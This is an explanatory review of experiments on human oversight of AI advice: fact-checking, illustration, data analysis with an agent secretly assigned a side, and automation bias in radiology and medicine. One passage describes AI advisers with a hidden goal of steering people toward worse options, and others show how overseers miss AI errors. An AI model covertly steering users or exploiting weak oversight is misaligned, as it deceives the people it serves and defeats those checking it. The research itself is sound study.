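The drop in effort is less certain in a stricter comparison of only each person's first arrangement. Use of outside sources was 3.5 percentage points lower with the assessment and clicks on the Google link were 4.1 points lower, but time spent did not fall, and none of these differences was clearly more than chance. This comparison has only a fifth of the data. People who worked under several arrangements may also have saved their effort for the statements where they had no help.

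### The value of selective automation

In three of the five arrangements, people made every decision. In one of these they saw no AI assessment, in another they saw the exact assessment, and in the third they saw one of three coarse values (24, 57 or 81 percent), which the researchers compare to a stoplight. The other two arrangements used selective automation, and in one of them people also saw the AI's assessment of the statements left to them. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated statements counted as taking zero time.

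| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | Exact assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three coarse assessments | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No individual assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

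Selective automation raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut the human work by more than half, compared with showing people every AI assessment and letting them decide. People were still useful, because the AI alone would have been right only 73.3 percent of the time. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest added just 0.2 points, which could be chance.

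The researchers also calculated that a statistical rule that optimally combined each person's answer with the AI's assessment would be right 75.3 percent of the time, so a more elaborate collaboration could have added little accuracy.

All errors counted equally in this experiment, and the AI was considered confident when its assessment was above 69 percent or below 33 percent. Near those limits, almost a third of the automated decisions were wrong, and no one checked them. If the AI's mistakes could kill patients, a hospital would want people to check many more of its decisions.

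### Why overconfidence cost more than lost effort

People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues used the statements people judged without seeing an AI assessment to estimate how good people's own information was, then calculated what a perfect reasoner would conclude from that information and the AI's assessment together.

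In a simplified version of this analysis, each source of evidence has a weight, and the correct weight is 1. Participants gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. Suppose a person's own search suggests odds of 3 to 1 that a statement is false, while the AI's assessment implies odds of 4 to 1 that it is true. If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, the statement is 57 percent likely to be true. With the participants' weights, the odds of 3 become 3^1.6, or 5.8, and the odds of 4 become 4^0.8, or 3.0. The person concludes that the statement is only 34 percent likely to be true and wrongly rejects the AI's answer.

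The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the low weight people put on the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Lost effort also had a small effect, since the skipped searches would evidently have taught people little. Because people searched less when they saw an assessment, their own information pointed to the right answer 0.1 percentage points less often on average, and 2.7 points less often where the AI was confident that a statement was false. However, this estimate assumes that time, outside sources and clicks on the link capture all the effort that matters, so it would not include any loss from people thinking less carefully during the same number of seconds.

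Professionals may make the opposite mistake. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and two other colleagues, radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. In the example above, a radiologist with these weights would put the probability at 36 percent and also reject the AI's answer, but out of distrust in the AI rather than overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. In either case, more checking would not fix the problem unless the overseer also learned to weigh the evidence better.

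### What a stronger AI would change

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. If people responded to its assessments as they did to GPT-4o's, the best arrangement would send them 14 percent of the statements, down from 46 percent with GPT-4o. Accuracy would be 86.7 percent, barely above the AI's own. If people saw the AI's assessments but had to make every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent.

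On a task like this, requiring a person to make every decision would now do more harm than good, and even well-targeted checking by laypeople would hardly be worth their time. However, the estimate takes V(x) from people who used a much weaker AI, and people might check even less if they find that an AI is almost always right. Some of the AI's remaining errors also result from faults in the answer key. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

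### Reconciling the two experiments

Compared with people who had no AI, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI spent 7 percent less time, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers who saw an assessment spent 8 percent less. The experiments found similar drops in effort, although the recruiters' 7 percent could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues describe their drop as smaller than Dell'Acqua's, which they put at nearly 40 percent, but that figure compares recruiters who had the better AI with recruiters who had the worse one. The worse AI made recruiters take much longer, and the reason remains unexplained.

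The form of the advice is a likely reason for the difference. Recruiters had one accuracy figure for all of the AI's recommendations, so those with the worse AI had reason to doubt every one of them. Fact-checkers had a probability for each statement and could save their effort for the uncertain ones.

The tasks also differed in how much effort could help. A fact-checker can often settle a question with a search, but a résumé contains only hints about someone's math score. This may be why recruiters with the worse AI gained so little from their extra time.

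Stakes are a less likely explanation, because the payments were similar. If Dell'Acqua's bonus were spread evenly over the 32 scored applications, each correct decision would be worth about 63 cents, compared with 35 cents and a lottery chance for the fact-checkers. Larger differences in stakes could still matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake overrode AI advice more often, which made their answers more accurate.

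The participants also differed. The recruiters were professionals who, like the radiologists, may have been reluctant to accept outside advice. That reluctance would explain why they overruled even a perfect AI.

A theoretical result gives another reason to doubt that the better AI made recruiters less accurate. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that AI advice cannot make decisions worse on average when the question has only two possible answers, such as true or false. Their proof assumes that people weigh evidence correctly, that they can check as much or as little as they like, and that the effort of checking depends on how much uncertainty it removes.

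Suppose a person always checks until they are 90 percent sure. If the AI's advice leaves them 70 percent sure, they will keep checking until they reach 90 percent, as they would have without it. If it leaves them 95 percent sure, they will stop immediately and be right more often than before. The AI saves them effort without reducing their accuracy. The result is different in Dell'Acqua's model because anyone who skips a check in that model gives up certainty.

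Fact-checkers can stop after one search or continue, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues assume, and V(x) is convex, as their theorem predicts. But the guarantee fails when there are three possible truths. In one of their examples, a treatment is very valuable for severe cases, slightly helpful for low-risk ones and harmful for a third group. Advice can make a doctor sure enough to stop testing, even though another test would have led to better decisions. Expert work often involves more than two possibilities, so experiments with yes-or-no questions may understate the harm from skipped checks.

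### Newer experiments on the quality of advice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. An overseer may therefore miss errors because finding one creates more work, even if the AI is not especially reliable.

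Beck and colleagues do not list an effect of the quality of the first three suggestions among their main results, and the bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured in a survey at least a week earlier. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so skeptics may be more careful people in general, and making others more skeptical might not improve their performance.

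In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people looked for information in videos, either alone or with an AI that was helpful or deceptive. People with the deceptive AI were 24 percent faster than people without AI on long videos and 1.5 percent slower on short ones. The helpful AI saved more time on long videos. Some people with the deceptive AI probably became suspicious and rechecked the video. Recruiters with the worse AI also took longer, but they had read about its mistakes in advance.

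## What experts contribute when they produce work with AI

The recruiters and fact-checkers judged cases that somebody else had prepared. Many experts now use AI to produce something themselves, such as a drawing or a statistical analysis, and are responsible for the result. Besides checking the AI's output, they decide what to make, how to make it and when it is good enough.

People who produce work with AI often say they keep the important parts for themselves. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it. They tended to delegate tasks that were boring or easy to verify, and they kept high-level design and matters of taste. A year later they had far more output to supervise. *How employment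 is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees did in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

Surveys like these cannot show how well people do the part they keep. Experiments with illustrators and data analysts give some idea.

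### Illustrators who stopped sooner

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 artists to draw two illustrations for passages from well-known novels. Everyone drew the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, an AI that generates pictures from written descriptions, while the other 51 again worked without AI. All the artists had up to 150 minutes for each illustration. They each received 100 yuan, and the eight best pictures in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan (about $280 to $1,400).

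Many of the participants, whom the paper calls professional illustrators, were students. Their average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design. The results therefore apply more to trained beginners than to experienced professionals.

The artists recorded their screens or desks as they worked, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve art professors and industry professionals scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100, without knowing who had used AI. The researchers could then plot how a picture's quality rose with the time spent on it.

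The artists reached an average score of 53 in 15 minutes with AI, compared with 60 minutes without it. Progress with AI then slowed sharply. After about 60 minutes, another 15 minutes with AI brought no measurable improvement on average, whereas artists without AI kept improving for about two hours. Among people who used the full 150 minutes, pictures made with AI were not significantly better than those made without it.

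These curves come from the two thirds of participants who supplied usable recordings. They may also exaggerate AI's early advantage, because a generated picture looks finished immediately, while a half-finished drawing looks poor even if the artist has already decided on its composition.

Access to AI reduced the average time spent on an illustration by 24 minutes. Only 79 percent of the artists with access used the AI, so the reduction among users was probably about 30 minutes. The effect was larger than in the experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers. Artists most often worked up to the time limit without AI, and many still did with it, but a second cluster finished after about an hour.

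Final quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations on average, but this could easily be chance, since the estimate is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. So the typical artist saved time without any loss of quality that the judges could detect.

Chen, Gong and colleagues put more emphasis on the 36 percent of artists whose second picture scored lower than their first. Most of these artists had spent less time on the second picture. The researchers conclude that for this group, the harm from lower motivation outweighed the direct help from AI. However, an artist's scores vary from one picture to the next, and if AI had made no difference, about half of the artists would have scored lower on their second picture. The figure therefore does not show that AI harmed 36 percent of artists, or which artists it harmed.

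### Whether the artists relaxed their standards

Artists whose pictures had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes were 3 percentage points more likely to stop before the next 15. This relationship was about equally strong with and without AI. Chen, Gong and colleagues infer that artists were just as willing to trade time for quality when they used AI, and that in both cases they stopped when more work no longer improved the picture enough to be worth the time. They reached that point sooner with AI because further work improved the picture less.

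An invented example shows how the same rule can lead to a worse picture with a better tool.

| Time worked | Quality without AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 | 58 |
| 60 minutes | 50 | 64 |
| 90 minutes | 62 | 68 |
| 120 minutes | 70 | 71 |
| 150 minutes | 73 | 73 |

Suppose an artist keeps working as long as the next half hour will add at least 7 points. Without AI, the artist works for two hours and reaches 70. With AI, the artist stops after 30 minutes at 58, because the next half hour would add only 6 points. The picture made with AI is at least as good at every time in the table, but the finished picture is 12 points worse. The artist is still better off, because the 90 minutes saved are worth 21 points to them at 7 points per half hour, but a client who pays a fixed price is worse off.

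The artist has lowered the quality that work must reach before it leaves the studio from 70 to 58, but will still do as much work as before for a given improvement. Whether their standards have relaxed depends on which of these counts as a standard. Urging the artist to care more would not address the drop in quality, because they already care as much as they did before. An employer would have to make the last few points worth more to the artist or easier to achieve.

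The evidence that the real artists used the same rule for stopping with and without AI is weaker than the paper suggests. They responded equally strongly to a smaller improvement in both cases, but they could still have been more willing to stop with AI whatever the improvement. In the paper's regression, an artist whose picture had not improved in the last 15 minutes had a 17 percent chance of stopping with AI and a 10 percent chance without it. In the control group, the chance hardly changed between the first and second illustrations (11 and 12 percent). The last improvement would have to shrink by more than 20 points to raise the chance of stopping by the same 7 percentage points, according to the regression. So diminishing returns may explain only part of why people with AI stopped sooner, although the gap between 17 and 10 percent is only borderline evidence.

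If the gap is real, it may be because people relax once a picture looks good. The researchers noticed a small group of artists, mostly in the task with AI, who stopped just after a large improvement. They suggest these artists were aiming for a certain quality and quit when they reached it.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers measured time and quality and did not ask artists how motivated they felt. They found effort crowd-out, which does not require any loss of motivation.

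Chen, Gong and colleagues argue that the same pattern will appear wherever people work with generative AI. If excellent work takes as long with AI as without it, faster progress at the start must mean slower progress later. This holds only as long as AI doesn't shorten the total time, and image generators have improved since the experiment took place in 2024.

For an expert checking a good AI draft, as for these artists, most additional minutes will change nothing. But an artist can see what the last 15 minutes added to the picture, while a checker who has found no errors in that time doesn't know whether the draft is clean or whether they have missed something. Stopping when more work no longer improves the result is therefore a much less reliable rule for checking than for drawing.

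### Analysts whose agent had taken a side

Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about data analysis with an AI agent, which is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions about what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. The paper behind the post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

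The analysts received data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The work took about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

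The analysts had to make four choices of method on the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms with and without the service after statistical adjustment, or to compare how each group changed over time
- whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for enrolled farms
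- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, leave the data intact and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

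Across the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the agent's effect, because they would have matched it half the time by chance even if it had no influence. The paper's main estimate, which corrects for this, is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. This means the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, analysts would have made the same choice whatever the agent favored, and they happened to agree with it in half of those. Influence was strong on all four decisions, with agreement rates between 81 and 92 percent according to RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026), an article on an Argentine technology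 site.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The side it took moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This is plausible because when a board sets a threshold of 3 or 4 percent, a method that moves the estimate by a few points can change the recommendation. An analyst could think hard about that final step and still have the coin flips for the earlier choices decide it.

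### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, most analysts remembered what they had chosen, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15 percent is weak evidence that the agent influenced the analysts without their noticing, although news reports interpreted these figures that way. Someone who has to explain why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason about farms, and may not say who first suggested it. They might do the same if a colleague had suggested it. If the agent's argument convinced them, it has also become their own reason.

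RedUSERS reports that the analysts who considered the recommendation mostly their own had followed the agent as much as the other analysts had. So an employer could not identify the more independent analysts by asking them how independent they had been.

Even before AI, experts could be influenced by information without acknowledging it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which real estate agents and students saw listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

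### How much the trial can show

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent did not make a mistake. Someone with no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and saves the time needed to form a preference. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, and the trial did not measure overreliance in that sense.

The people who rely on the analysis bear the loss. A board that asks an expert for a recommendation expects the expert to have thought about the choices behind it. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. A second opinion may not help if both experts use the same agent. When Anthropic's researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs, according to KIberblick. A board that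 hired two analysts to work separately, as German screening centers do with two radiologists, could receive the same agent's choices twice and take the agreement as confirmation.

The trial also differs from ordinary work. The researchers used a single task with synthetic data and told the agent to argue for one side, whereas an agent without such instructions might present both. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis professionally for two years or less. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could have detected only large differences.

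The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, and late registration gives less protection. This hardly matters for the effect of 72 percentage points, which no reasonable change in the analysis could have produced, but it matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation.

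The trial had no randomized group without an agent, but 11 of the 61 people the researchers recruited chose not to use it. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those made with the agent (about three of 50). The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. The gap in errors is too large to be chance, but people who decline to use an agent may differ from those who accept it in skill or how seriously they take the task. If even part of the gap is due to the agent, the analysts who used it gave up some of their own judgment but produced more competent work, which many employers would accept.

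Expertise may count for more when an agent's work can be clearly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals with different levels of data science skill as they took the same hiring test with the same AI agent and thought aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often left the test unfinished because they broke the problem into parts and scrutinized the agent's work. The sample is small, participants chose how much to delegate, and thinking aloud may have kept them attentive. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's trial is plausible, because expertise helps people recognize an invalid method but may not help them choose between two valid ones.

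### Persuasion or too little effort

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* leaves open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". The answer matters because more effort would mainly help those who went along.

Several results suggest that many analysts went along with the agent. KIberblick reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 percent of decisions. In 77 percent, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had expressed one, and many analysts probably had no view yet. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

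Other results suggest that the agent persuaded the analysts. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. They had thought about the question at least enough to have an answer. The analysts could also repeat the agent's arguments after they lost access to it, so they must have read and absorbed them.

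Neither result is conclusive. An analyst with a weak preference may switch because it is easier than arguing with the agent about a choice that seems minor. People asked for a reason can also repeat an argument they remember, even if it played no part in their decision. The trial would need another group of analysts whose agent stated its preference without giving reasons. The difference between the two groups' switching rates would show how much of the switching was due to the arguments. The arguments most likely explain only part of it, since the 39 percent of decisions where analysts showed no sign of a view and the 60 percent rate of switching probably have different causes.

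A study of laypeople shows that a person can discuss a decision at length with a one-sided adviser and still favor a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of them clearly best, and participants discussed it with an AI adviser for at least ten turns. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a worse option.

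The steering advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. Most people still called these advisers helpful, although fewer did so than with the neutral advisers. Giving the advisers a set of established manipulation techniques did not reliably increase the effect, so choosing what to tell people and what to leave out was apparently enough to steer them.

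These advisers worked against the user, while Anthropic's agent argued honestly for a reasonable option. But in both experiments, people heard mostly one side. More effort would help only if it went into finding the other side, for example by asking the agent for the best argument against its own advice. Reading the agent's case more carefully could just make it more convincing. Asking experts for their own view first might also help, but the 60 percent switching rate suggests many would abandon that view when the agent disagreed.

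### Believing that AI did the work

The illustrators and the analysts all had real help from an AI. Nikolova and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also put in less effort when they only believe an AI has done the creative part. They summarized the experiment for the Brookings Institution in *When people think AI did the creative work*.

In nationally representative samples, 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands read that many people do not drink enough water, and then rated three slogans for a campaign about it. Half of them, chosen at random, read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half read that AI marketing software had written the same slogans. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after seeing the slogans. At the end, they could propose a slogan of their own, which the researchers used as a measure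 of effort.

Believing that the slogans came from AI made the task feel very slightly less meaningful to people, by 0.07 standard deviations. It also reduced the share who offered their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 13 percent, since about 26 percent of participants offered one.

People in the AI group also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. Someone who thinks the existing slogans are weak should see more room for a better one, so the AI group should have contributed more if they had weighed effort against improvement, as the illustrators seem to have done. They contributed less, which suggests a loss of interest. They may also have assumed that an organization that gets its slogans from software would not care much about theirs. The small drop in meaning does not show which explanation is right, because the label could have affected meaning and effort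 separately.

If this was a loss of inner motivation, payment and monitoring, the usual causes of motivation crowding-out, did not cause it. An employer could then weaken people's motivation just by introducing AI, before adding any bonus or audit.

The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a task they had no stake in, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about radiologists or analysts. The experiment also measured whether people volunteered an idea, which is different from checking someone else's. The results may even be encouraging about checking, since people judged the same slogans more harshly when they thought an AI had written them. An expert with the same attitude might be quicker to find fault with an AI's draft but less willing to improve it.

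## What experts do when the AI is wrong

Experts in several medical experiments received advice that was definitely wrong, whereas the analysts in Anthropic's trial chose between defensible options. Many of the medical experts followed the wrong advice, particularly the less experienced ones. It is harder to tell whether they had stopped checking, and whether the same advice from a colleague would have misled them as often.

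### Wrong suggestions and false alerts in radiology

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent.

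Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the trade news site Diagnostic Imaging. The drop from 80 to 20 percent therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60 percent of the time on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20.

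In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) did include unassisted readings. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each read every scan once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm, and on the other ten all its marks were right. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images, rather than judge the images themselves first.

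The table shows how the results changed from reading without AI to reading with it. The first two columns of results cover the false alerts, on which each group of three radiologists made 30 judgments in total.

| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" | Recommended a follow-up MRI | Seconds per scan | True aneurysms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 228 → 164 | 69% → 100% |
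| Moderate | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 157 → 126 | 97% → 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 154 → 118 | 94% → 97% |

Only the inexperienced group changed its ratings and recommendations by more than chance could explain. But the very experienced radiologists saved almost as much time with the AI, 23 percent compared with 28 percent for the inexperienced group, so a faster reading does not necessarily mean a worse check. The experts apparently used the AI's marks to find places to examine, then relied on their own knowledge to dismiss the false ones. This evidence is only suggestive because each group had just three people. The times are also averages over all scans, so they don't show how long anyone spent on a false alert.

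The AI that misled the inexperienced radiologists also helped them find every aneurysm. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2 percent of patients have one and take the AI's typical accuracy from an earlier review, which implies a false alert for about 16 percent of patients. Only about one alert in ten would then be real. (The paper gives one in nine, but this is the ratio of true alerts to false ones.) If inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, among 1,000 patients they would find about six more aneurysms with the AI and recommend about 65 more follow-up scans for healthy vessels. They would probably become more skeptical if nine alerts in ten were false, so 65 is likely too high.

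Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Such deference involves neither persuasion nor lack of effort. Their worry has some basis. *Augmentation or erosion* explains that a doctor may be liable either for a misdiagnosis made by following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one.

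### Cancers the AI did not mark

Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment trusted that the AI's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment did not test whether this trust was safe. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in mammography. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service read 60 cases while cameras tracked their eyes, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

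Their eye movements changed much less. On these cases, the readers' gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it, and stayed for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These drops of about 6 and 4 percent could matter if the missing glances would have landed on the cancer. But readers may instead have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. In that case, their accuracy fell because of how they interpreted the missing mark, and a longer search would not have helped them much.

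False alerts had the opposite effect from the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Readers correctly cleared 21 percent of the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked when they read without AI, and 39 percent when they read with it. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score between 10 and 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. One normal mammogram had three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it without AI, but only two did when they saw the scores.

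The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see at a screening center, and everyone read without AI before reading with it, so the comparison is imperfect. But the experiment is one of the few to record both what experts looked at and what they missed.

### Physicians and nurses with misleading advice

A written diagnosis is harder to inspect than a mark on an image because its reasoning can be wrong in less obvious ways. Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The trial's registration, listed on Veeva as *Automation Bias in Physician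 LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but recognizable to trained doctors.

All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received flawed recommendations still averaged only 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 85 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The recommendations contained errors in only three of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

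About 70 percent of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors do not seem to have discouraged them from using it. The trial does not show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI, because both groups had AI.

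A larger experiment with nurses did include unassisted work. Rayo, Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University use a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI on cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

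*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. A drop of more than 100 percent means that they were more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average concern rating of 8 and other patients a 4. A 100 percent drop would shrink that 4-point gap to zero, and a 120 percent drop would leave the nurse slightly more worried about the patients who were in no danger.

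The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, so they knew enough to correct it. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor AI performance.

The researchers think the errors arose because the predictions changed how nurses interpreted patients' data, not because the nurses lacked effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. They base this on further analyses suggesting that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. That finding fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that some nurses looked at less of the data, since a nurse who barely looked at it would also fail to tell good predictions from bad ones.

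### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, replying to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who consulted an outdated textbook or a mistaken senior colleague would probably also have scored lower than one with a reliable source. If so, the lower scores do not show that physicians trust machines too much, or that they made less effort because an AI was helping. The objection also applies to the experiments with radiologists and nurses, because none of those experiments compared the AI's wrong advice with the same advice from a person.

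*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) supports the objection most directly. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told the physicians that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy whichever source the physicians thought it had. Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

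The effect of correct advice may depend more on its labeled source. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a follow-up with the same materials in which physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. Yet they rated the advice almost equally whichever source they believed it came from. Experts' opinions of an adviser are therefore a poor guide to how much they will use its advice, which is a reason to measure their decisions directly.

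An experiment with teachers provides evidence against the objection. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work that already had a score of 5 out of 10, and asked what score it deserved. The researchers randomly attributed the existing score to a colleague or to an AI, and varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, a checklist showed that four of the five answers were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2.

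When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own marks still missed the fair score by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the harsh score, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the remaining error in the colleague group. When the score was too lenient, labeling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made no clear difference. The estimate for lenient scores is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, although a separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

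These results show that a machine label can make experts less willing to correct a mistake, even when the right answer is in front of them. They also support much of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument, because more than four fifths of the error that remained under the AI label also remained when the suggested score was attributed to a colleague. Some of that error may not have come from the suggestion at all, since teachers might have given the work a 7 anyway, and no group graded it without a suggestion.

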